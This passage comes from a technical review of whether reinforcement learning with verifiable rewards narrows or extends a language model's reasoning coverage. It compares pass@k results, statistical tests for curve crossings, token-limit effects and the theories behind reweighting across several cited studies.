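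The choice of algorithm made little difference. On the test problems, the six algorithms reached between 67.0% and 69.7% at 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the base model, and three matched or slightly beat it. On MATH500, all six beat the base model, by at most 1.2 points. These results don't support the claim that base models always solve more problems at large k. However, the GRPO result comes from step 150, before it lost most of the coverage it eventually lost. With every algorithm, pass@1 on the test problems stayed at least 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

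Two changes to the training recipe had larger effects. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128, though that run was also shorter. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This drop is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep the model close to its base model.

### Checks on the base model's successes

A base model could outscore a trained one at large k just by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts.

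| Benchmark | Base model: hard problems with sound reasoning | Trained model: hard problems with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

A problem counts here if at least one correct answer had valid reasoning, and the AIME24 row leaves out one ambiguous case for the base model. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the base models relied on lucky guesses more than the trained models did. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance.

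Another possibility is that the trained model can still produce the rare solutions but samples with too little randomness to find them. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On one competition benchmark, this meant a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap. Raising the temperature makes all of a model's choices more random, and doesn't specifically restore the solutions that training made less likely.

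They also used perplexity to test whether the trained model's answers would be unusual for the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means that the text is more predictable to the model. For each of two AIME24 problems, they sampled 16 answers from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, which suggests that the trained model writes the kind of text the base model already tends to write.

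Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a single decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one step that the base model would take only once in a million tries. That step raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never produce that solution.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another model's answers, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve, while a version trained with reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities while distillation can extend them. The comparison suggests that the source of the training answers affects narrowing, since supervised training on new material from a stronger model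 widened coverage.

### What it takes to establish a crossing

Pass@k curves are estimates, so two plotted curves can cross by chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) examines how much evidence is needed to show that a crossing is real. D(k) is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same problems. A crossing means that D(k) is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

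Separate error bars at each k can't establish whether the trained model scores below the base model at some k. A 95% error bar is wrong 5% of the time at one chosen k, but a reader who checks 128 values of k is more likely to find a false loss. The usual correction for multiple comparisons is far too strict here because it treats the 128 comparisons as if they were nearly independent. Pass@40 and pass@41, for example, are computed from the same sampled answers, so their errors are almost identical.

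Yang's test takes these shared errors into account:

1. For each problem, estimate the difference between the models at every k. The average over problems is D(k).
2. Simulate the noise. Take each problem's deviation from the average, multiply it by a random number and add up the results. Use the same random number for all values of k on that problem, so that errors at neighbouring values stay correlated. Repeat this 4,000 times.
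3. In each simulation, find the largest deviation from zero at any k, measured in standard errors. The value that 95% of simulations stay below sets the width of a band around the whole curve.
4. Certify a crossing only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

In one of the main comparisons, the band extends about 2.55 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary error bar. A related one-sided test checks only whether the trained model falls behind at any k. In a simulated example with a small but real loss, this test detected the loss about 22% of the time, while the usual correction detected it 11% of the time.

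Yang applied the method to nine public RLVR models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Half of the 1,000 test problems came from MATH500 and half from the training data of the DeepScaleR model. Six of the nine pairs of curves crossed visibly, including all four SimpleRL-Zoo pairs from Yue and colleagues' study. Only one, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair, met the criterion for a crossing. Its band dropped below zero only at k = 114 and above, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After a correction for testing several models, none of the nine pairs met the criterion.

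The crossings could still be real. The estimated losses at 128 attempts for the three Qwen SimpleRL-Zoo models were 1.7 to 2.5 points, all in the direction that Yue and colleagues reported. Yang also didn't retest Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found the 9-point gap. The tests had little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). In simulations, this chance was 21% for ProRL, a model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. Detecting a loss that small 80% of the time would take about 8,000 problems.

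More problems help much more than further samples on the same ones. With m problems, the variance of the estimated D(k) is

(1/m) × (variance of the true difference between problems + sampling noise within problems).

Adding samples per problem shrinks only the second term, while adding problems shrinks both. For DeepScaleR at 16,000 tokens, a test with a strict significance threshold would detect the loss 88% of the time using 4,000 problems with 128 samples each. With the same total number of samples spread over 1,000 problems, it would detect the loss 49% of the time. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so it can illustrate a crossing but is far too small to measure a loss of one or two points.

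### How token limits change the result

A model that runs out of tokens before giving its answer gets no credit. This can distort comparisons because base models often write longer or less focused answers than trained models. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at three token limits on the same 1,000 problems. Its base model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

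| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 (k = 64) | no crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible from k = 27, not certified |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | certified crossing |

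DeepScaleR's lead over the base model at a limit of 8,000 tokens shrank by more than half once both models had enough tokens to finish their answers. The short limit had also hidden a loss at large k by lowering the base model's score. The certified result isn't especially strong, because neither half of the problem set was enough to establish the loss on its own.

A token limit can also put the trained models at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer, the trained models ran out of tokens more often than the base model and scored below it at every k. With 8,000 tokens, they scored above it at k = 1, and there was no good evidence that the base model overtook them at larger k.

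Truncation probably doesn't explain the main crossovers in Yue and colleagues' study. They allowed 16,384 tokens, and even at Yang's lower limit of 8,000, the 7- to 32-billion-parameter Qwen base models ran out of tokens on at most 2% of answers. Truncation matters much more for models that reason at length, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model that failed to finish 78% of its answers. The corresponding trained models looked far better at every k partly because they had learned to end their answers.

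Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, fixed the analysis in advance, and gave four trained models 32,768 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. The base models of all four had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Where the trained model first falls behind (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
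| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | no supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | no supported loss |

Both crossings among the smaller models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their base model still ran out of tokens on 7.8% of answers, but this lowers the base model's score, so it can't be why the trained models scored lower than the base model at large k.

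The results for the larger models show that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy on single answers without a detectable loss at 128 attempts. This doesn't mean that size protects against narrowing, because the four models also differ in their training data and methods, and the SimpleRL-Zoo curves crossed visibly at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Equally hard problems can change in opposite directions

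The base model solved each of two AIME problems in this test in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The difference isn't due to chance. When Yang split the trained model's answers into two halves of 64, the first problem had 53 correct answers in one half and 52 in the other, and the second had none in either.

Yang found this kind of divergence in all 20 comparisons, which included programming problems and models from outside the Qwen family. The same base success rate can therefore lead to a range of success rates after training. Yang describes this range with a Markov kernel, which assigns each base success rate a probability distribution over the success rates after training.

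At large k, pass@k depends on how success rates are spread across problems as well as on their average. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so that its pass@256 is 92%. If training raises both success rates to 4%, pass@256 becomes almost 100%. If training raises one to 8% and lowers the other to zero, the average success rate is still 4%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yang found that success on hard problems rose on average after training, using a model that allowed for different outcomes at the same base success rate. Fitting a single curve, which ignores this spread, implied instead that DeepScaleR became worse at problems with a base success rate below 2.6%, and ProRL at those below 4.3%. Yang also calculated what would happen if every problem changed by the average amount for its difficulty. ProRL's crossing disappeared, and DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to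 k = 51. Uneven effects therefore explain much of the loss, but not necessarily all of it.

One possible cause is how a model's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model has a 0.1 probability of solving each of two problems. On the first, all its errors are the same answer, which has probability 0.9. On the second, they are spread over 90 answers with probability 0.01 each. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, a simple form of sharpening, lowers the success rate on the first problem to about 1% but raises it on the second to about 53%. Rewarding correct answers raises both rates, but the difference remains. The ideal KL-penalized solution described earlier doesn't include this extra sharpening, so two problems with the same initial success rate would end up with the same final rate.

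### Problems that the trained model stops solving

After 128 attempts per problem, the difference in coverage is simply

D(128) = (problems gained − problems lost) / all problems.

DeepScaleR lost 33 of the 1,060 problems and gained 12, while ProRL lost 33 and gained 11. Across the pairs whose curves crossed, the lost problems made up about 2 to 3% of the test set. Yang calls these problems "locked" because the trained model keeps returning to wrong answers.

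Yang emphasizes that removing these problems from the data eliminates every crossover. At the largest k, this result is guaranteed because the removal deletes every loss and keeps every gain. The number of problems that would look locked by chance is more informative. The last column of the table gives the probability of no correct answers in another 128 attempts if a problem's success rate stayed at the rate observed in the base model.

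| Base model's correct answers out of 128 | Number of problems | Never solved by DeepScaleR | Never solved by ProRL | Expected with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| 2 | 22 | 32% | 32% | 13% |
| 3–4 | 20 | 20% | 30% | 2–5% |
| 5–8 | 26 | 19% | 12% | under 1% |

Many of the losses in the first row could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the last two rows, where the base model found an answer several times and the trained model never did. Chance also makes some problems look newly solved, so it doesn't bias the net number of problems lost.

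Further sampling confirmed that some losses are close to complete. In ProRL's earlier test with 16,000 tokens, 22 locked problems had no correct answer after 256 attempts. Yang drew another 4,096 answers to each, and 13 problems still had no correct answer.

The failures weren't caused by answers being cut off or by faulty checking. On DeepScaleR's 33 locked problems, more than 99% of answers finished normally and gave a final result, and a second check found no correct answers that the verifier had missed. The most common wrong answer made up about half of the attempts on a typical locked problem, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems the model could still solve. For ProRL's 22 locked problems, the share was 88%. In about half of the DeepScaleR cases where a comparison was possible, the base model already gave the same wrong answer most often.

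One of these problems is to find the volume of a unit cube after removing all points within a certain distance of any corner. The eight removed pieces overlap slightly along the edges. Subtracting their volumes without allowing for this gives 89/125, while the correct answer is 179/250. The trained model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In one of those 125, its output mentioned the overlap, then expressed doubt and returned to the simpler calculation.

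ProRL often failed even when given the start of a correct solution. Yang tested this on nine locked problems, using solutions by the base model. With up to 128 tokens of a solution, ProRL never reached the right answer. With 4,096 tokens, it succeeded in 17% of attempts, mostly on a single problem. The full solutions had a median length of 5,813 tokens, so much was still left to complete. Even so, choosing the wrong opening words can't be the only cause of the losses.

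### Reinforcement learning and supervised training up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of a training method, so Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same pool of 8,000 problems. Four used GRPO for 100 updates, with different group sizes or a weaker KL penalty. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning.

The test set had 3,000 new problems. Yang first drew 256 answers per problem from each model, then 4,096 fresh answers per problem on the 700 hardest. Every model had already solved each of the other 2,300 at least nine times, so further attempts could hardly change the result.

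| Training | First k at which the model trails its base model | Difference at k = 4,096 | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 points | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 points | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 points | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker KL penalty | 216 | −0.47 points | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never | +0.80 points | +0.23 to +1.37 |

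All four GRPO models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096, though by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. Only the version with groups of 8 had a certified crossing, and by k = 4,096 all four bands included zero. The supervised model was ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead.

The results at 4,096 attempts had to be measured directly, because Yang's best estimates from the first 256 answers had the wrong sign for two of the five models. If a model's success rate is 1 in 1,000 on one problem and 1 in 100,000 on another, it will usually solve neither in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second.

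How the supervised result bears on RFT depends on where the training solutions came from, and Yang's descriptions conflict. According to the main text and the list of training settings, the model learned from reference solutions, which were available for 1,405 of the 8,000 problems. Another part of the appendix describes the same training as rejection-sampled and based on verified solutions, which would make it a form of RFT.

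The supervised model was more likely trained on reference solutions. Three passes over 1,405 examples in batches of 32 give the reported 132 updates, which fits one supplied solution per problem. Sampling from the base model would probably have produced correct answers to many more than 1,405 of the 8,000 problems. If the model was trained on reference solutions, it learned from work it hadn't written, as in distillation, and its lead is little evidence about training on a model's own answers. If the solutions did come from the base model, the result would be some of the best evidence that a round of RFT can widen coverage even at thousands of attempts.

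GRPO also changed the model more than supervised training did. With groups of 8, GRPO raised pass@1 by 23 points, compared with 12 for supervised training. The average number of distinct final answers per problem fell from 18.2 in the base model to 8.6 with supervised training and about 4 with GRPO. The supervised model might have kept its coverage partly because it changed less. Learning from supplied solutions doesn't always preserve coverage either. Cobbe and colleagues saw coverage fall after the first few passes over human-written solutions, and Havrilla and colleagues found a lower pass@96 after supervised fine-tuning.

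All four GRPO models failed on seven problems that the base and supervised models solved. Solving one of them required using Chebyshev's inequality to find a guaranteed bound on a probability. The base model found the correct bound once in 256 attempts and more often used an approximation based on the normal distribution. Supervised training raised the number of correct answers to 39. The GRPO models never gave the correct bound and used the approximation more than 80% of the time.

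### Losing rare solutions before training can reinforce them

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers a different explanation, based on the small number of answers sampled during training. The problems most at risk, which Zhou calls boundary problems, are those the base model solves roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time, rarely but often enough to succeed within 256 attempts. A group of eight answers to such a problem often contains no correct one, and the group then contributes nothing to the GRPO update. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the shared weights and makes the model more likely to give its usual answers. The rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it often enough.

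Zhou makes the simplifying assumption that the outcome of training depends on whether the base success rate p is above a threshold. If it is, the model ends up always right, and pass@k rises by (1 − p)^k. If p is below the threshold, the model ends up always wrong, and pass@k falls by 1 − (1 − p)^k. Zhou doesn't derive this threshold from GRPO. The first part of the argument would also apply to RFT, which learns nothing from such groups either.

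To test the idea, Zhou changed how GRPO treats problems at risk. The method draws eight answers to each problem from the base model and applies GRPO as usual if at least one is correct. If all eight are wrong, it only penalizes the model for moving away from the base model on that problem. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Omni-MATH, with three runs per method.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
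| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protection for problems at risk | 29.0% | 73.0% |

On a separate set of 3,000 problems, the model trained with GRPO reportedly failed on 654 boundary problems that the base model solved, compared with 91 for the model trained with protection. In single runs, leaving the at-risk problems out of training gave a pass@256 of 70.5%, and protecting a random 70% of problems gave 69.7%. If these results are right, it matters which problems are protected, and the penalty does more than keep the at-risk problems out of training.

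However, there are reasons to doubt Zhou's numbers. Eight scores, for the base model and first GRPO run at 1 and 256 attempts on Omni-MATH and MATH500, are identical to Yue and colleagues' results. Zhou describes the values as direct measurements from runs of 1,000 updates with 256 problems each, while Yue and colleagues' GRPO scores come from 150 steps with 128 problems each. Separate training runs with such different settings are very unlikely to agree to the first decimal place. An appendix table also lists an average of 201 lost problems for GRPO overall, although boundary problems alone account for 654. Zhou doesn't explain the difference. The experiment therefore adds little support to the theory until someone repeats it.

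Yang's counts are consistent with the theory that rare successes are the most vulnerable, but not with a fixed threshold. Of the problems that the base model solved five to eight times in 128 attempts, most were still solved after training, but a few dropped to zero correct answers. Any fixed threshold would also predict the same outcome for the two AIME problems with 14 correct answers each. Small groups could still contribute to the losses if chance decides which problems get a correct answer early in training.

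A direct test would vary the group size, because larger groups miss fewer rare solutions. Yang found no clear trend across groups of 4, 8 and 16, while Yue and colleagues saw a higher pass@128 with groups of 32 than with groups of 8. Neither result is decisive, because all of these groups are small enough to miss most rare solutions. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 4 contains no correct answer 96% of the time, and a group of 32 contains none 72% of the time. For a group of 256 the figure would be only 8%, so groups of that size would test the explanation much better.

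## The argument that training only reweights existing reasoning

Yue and colleagues concluded from their comparisons at large k that current forms of RLVR help a model find solutions it could already produce but don't teach it new reasoning. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A problem that the base model solves within k samples is within its ability.
2. Trained models solve almost no problems outside that set.
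3. The solutions that trained models write are probable under the base model.
4. Therefore, training adds no reasoning.

If the argument is sound, it should also apply to repeated RFT, which trains only on answers that the model wrote itself.

### Support and practical reach

The first premise depends heavily on k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows without limit, pass@k becomes the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. For a language model that share is 100%, as long as a correct solution fits within the token limit, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. They reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to be practical.

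The argument therefore has to be about which problems a model solves within a feasible number of samples (its practical reach), not about which answers it gives any probability above zero (its support).

A solution can have a probability of exactly zero only when sampling is truncated. Yue and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which ruled out any solution that needed a discarded token. But the model may have given that token a probability of 4% before truncation, and a small change in its weights could make the token available again.

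The table gives the chance that a model solves a problem at least once within a budget.

| Success probability per attempt | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 23% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 9.7% | 56% |
| 0.000001 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

If a base model fails a problem 1,024 times, its chance of success on each attempt could be one in a thousand (with some bad luck), one in a million, or far lower. These cases are very different for anyone who wants to train the model, but they produce the same result.

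People also usually mean more by ability than producing a correct answer within the budget. If only one of 1,024 answers is correct, someone still has to find it, so the base model can't solve the problem without a verifier. Lucky guesses can count as successes too, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. However, Yue and colleagues' reading of the solutions suggests that guessing didn't drive their results.

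### A theorem about zero probabilities

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) offered a theorem to support the second premise: if the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, so does the trained model. The proof follows training one update at a time. The model never samples an answer with zero probability, so that answer is never rewarded. Without a reward, its probability remains zero at the next update.

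The proof requires every training sample to come from the current model, so it doesn't cover learning from a teacher's solutions. It also treats an answer's probability as fixed unless the model samples that answer. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so training on one can make another more likely. Most importantly, the theorem is about answers with a probability of exactly zero, and Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that language models rarely assign one. They therefore also define empirical support, the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold set by the sampling budget.

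*SAGE* (2026) extends the theorem to this looser definition and concludes that ordinary RLVR can't give a noticeable probability to a correct answer whose probability was negligible in the base model. As a general claim, this conclusion conflicts with the KL-penalized solution described earlier, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.05, the probability of a problem's only correct answer would rise from one in a million to 99.8%. The current version of *The Invisible Leash* also shows that reweighting can make rare answers likely enough to sample. The real obstacle is sampling during training, because a developer who draws eight samples per problem will almost certainly never see a one-in-a-million answer, so training has nothing to reinforce.

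### Problems gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues' stronger evidence is a count of the problems that base and trained models solve when given very many attempts. On mathematics, they allowed up to 8,192 attempts per problem for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and 4,096 for the 14-billion-parameter models. On science, programming, logic and factual questions, they allowed 1,024 or 2,048. All the base models had already been fine-tuned. The OLMo-2 results cover only mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

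| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Gained, as a share of what the base model missed | Lost, as a share of what it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
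| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained, and in the first five rows, less than 2% of the problems the trained model solved were new. This is good evidence for the second premise at these budgets.

The ratio of losses to gains partly reflects how many problems the base models had already solved, because a model can gain only problems that its base model missed. In the first five rows, the base models solved three to six times as many problems as they missed. After adjusting for this, as the last two columns do, gains match or exceed losses for every model except ProRL. Many of the missed problems were also poor candidates for improvement. About 40% of those that neither ProRL nor its base model solved were factual questions, which the models probably missed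 because they lacked the knowledge. The table therefore shows a small net loss of coverage, but it doesn't show that hard problems are especially difficult to gain.

OLMo-2 probably shows more gains and losses partly because it had fewer attempts at each problem. With only 256, many problems are near the limit of what the model can solve, and some of them count as gains or losses by chance.

The theorem is about individual answers, but the table counts problems, so the table can't show new ways to solve a problem that the base model already solved.

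### How probable the new solutions were

Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested the third premise with perplexity, which is lower for text to which a model assigns a higher probability. In their first set of results, ProRL solved three olympiad problems that its base model missed. The base model's perplexity on ProRL's solutions was 1.52, compared with 1.32 for ProRL. They took this modest gap as a sign that the base model could already write the new solutions but was unlikely to do so.

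A 1,000-token text is about 10^61 times less likely at a perplexity of 1.52 than at 1.32. But the exact text of an ordinary solution is also extremely unlikely, because it could have been worded in countless other ways. The base model's chance of solving the problem is the sum of the probabilities of all correct texts, which is the success probability p that sampling already estimates. Perplexity can show that a trained model still writes in the base model's style, but not that the base model would have solved the problem.

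*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training selects among existing options. It trained some models on mathematics and others on instruction following, then tested each on the other task. It traced the change in their behavior to the first few tokens of a response, where training mainly reordered openings that the base model already used.

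### Similar gains without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether better sampling from the base model could match reinforcement learning. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the power 4 and rescaled, which makes likely answers much more likely. The method uses no training or verifier.

Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. For example, a model might start with word A 40% of the time and then always continue the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with word B and chooses equally among three continuations, so each complete B answer has a probability of 0.2. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so A becomes the more common start. Squaring only the probabilities of the first word gives 0.16 for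 A and 0.36 for B, which favors B even more. Sharpening complete answers therefore favors openings that lead to one very likely continuation over openings that lead to many unlikely ones.

Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the result:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens with the base model at a low temperature.
2. Choose a random point in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
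3. Compare the two versions. The more probable the new version is under the base model, the more likely the algorithm is to keep it, after a correction for how easily each rewrite could arise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

They compared this method, called power sampling, with GRPO models trained on the MATH dataset. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions.

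| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
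| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, and lowering the temperature alone achieved more than half. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat GRPO at every number of attempts above one and matched the base model when both had many attempts. The Phi results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that GRPO run barely improved performance in mathematics and made it worse in programming.

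These results strongly support the claim that much of the gain in single-answer accuracy comes from sharpening. The base model already assigned higher probabilities to the better answers. The resampling required about nine times as many tokens per answer. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), one of several follow-ups, uses the model's entropy to guide the resampling.

Power sampling works only when likely answers tend to be right. If one wrong answer dominates, sharpening makes a correct answer rarer, whereas training with a verifier could make it more common. Similar average scores therefore don't show that power sampling and GRPO improve performance on the same problems.

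### Evidence from inside the model

If training only changes which reasoning a model uses, the internal signals behind that reasoning might stay the same. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such signals in 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of RLVR. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions to GSM8K problems, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect these mistakes from the model's internal activations.

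Bangera and Gupta scored the probe by how often it ranks a random example with a mistake above a random example without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the mistake was an added 3, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Two other kinds of mistake gave similarly flat results. They also tested whether a second probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer token but close to chance on the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changed the model's output but not how it internally represents arithmetic mistakes.

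This fits the reweighting view, but the test is narrow. Accuracy on single answers rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study could not detect any earlier change. In a further check with more examples, the probe scored 0.98 at its best layer, so the signal could hardly become clearer. A model could also learn to plan better without becoming better at noticing a wrong sum.

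The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which Bangera and Gupta present as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting value fits that reading, but the rise, which amounts to only three of 128 problems, doesn't support it.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified internal features linked to the trained model's success on new tasks and amplified them directly in the base model's activations. The base model's accuracy rose substantially, so it evidently had useful mechanisms that it wasn't using. But the intervention depended on knowing which features to amplify, and training had in effect provided that information.

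### Whether reweighting can produce something new

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) assumes that a model has a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, and that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy. The paper proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any update that raises pass@1 makes at least one problem harder for the model. If the update makes the hardest problems harder, the base model must overtake the trained model on pass@k at large k.

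For example, suppose 80% of problems require strategy A, the rest require strategy B, and the right strategy succeeds half the time. A model that uses both equally often has a 0.25 probability of solving any given problem. If training makes it use A 90% of the time, the probability becomes 0.45 for problems that require A and 0.05 for those that require B, and average accuracy rises from 25% to 37%.

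However, this model uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. If it learned to recognize which problems need A and which need B, it would reach 0.5 on both. Liu also proves that no problem gets worse if each has its own independent policy and training follows the exact gradient. A real model is somewhere in between, since it can tell many problems apart but uses the same weights for all of them. The theorem also assumes that training doesn't make any strategy work better, so it can't settle whether training adds reasoning.

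Strategies can also consist of several steps. Suppose a problem needs two steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.01, independently of the other. It then solves the problem with probability 0.0001, so it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model solves the problem 81% of the time.

Formally, this is still reweighting, because the base model gave every token of the solution some probability. The solution would also have an unremarkable perplexity under the base model, because averaging over tokens hides a few unlikely steps. But the model almost always failed before training and now usually succeeds. With five such steps, the probability of success would rise from one in ten billion to 59%, and no realistic number of samples would have shown that the base model could solve the problem. So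 even if training only reweights, it can let a model solve problems that it could not solve in practice before.

A model that samples only the two-step problem would need about 10,000 attempts to find one correct answer. If the training set includes simpler problems that each need one of the steps, about 100 attempts on each would be enough. This works only if the model carries each step over to the combined problem, which experiments on composed skills test directly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues suggest something similar for a planning task called Boxnet, where ProRL's coverage reached 49% within 16,384 attempts, compared with 35% for its base model. The base model may have had the separate skills but rarely combined them correctly, though ProRL may also have learned to follow the required answer format more reliably.

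*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves for a simplified model that rewarding only final answers leads to the correct chain of steps if the base model's probability of choosing the right step at the start is high enough. If that probability is too low, training can reinforce flawed chains that sometimes reach the right answer.

### What the verifier adds

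Before training, how often a model gives an answer doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a right and a wrong answer equally often on every problem in a set. Power sampling can't favor the right one, because both are equally likely. The model wrote all the text it trains on, but the verifier adds information from outside the model by marking which answers are correct. If the right answers have something in common, such as checking a boundary case, the model can learn to do that on new problems too.

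Each verdict provides at most one bit of information, and much less when the result is predictable. The average is 1 bit at a success probability of 0.5, about 0.08 at 0.01, about 0.0015 at 0.0001, and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. After one round of ideal filtering on a problem, the model is always right, so a second round changes nothing.

Further rounds therefore help only if new correct answers keep appearing. Suppose training on easier problems raises the success probability on a harder one from 0.0001 to 0.01. With 64 samples, the chance of finding at least one correct answer rises from 0.6% to 47%. The next round can then train on that answer, which may bring still harder problems within reach. Without this kind of transfer, further rounds soon stop helping. Narrowing can also block this transfer. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*,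 training on instruction following made correct mathematical solutions harder to find and limited what later training on mathematics could achieve.

### Four meanings of "new reasoning"

People who disagree about whether training adds reasoning often mean different things by it:

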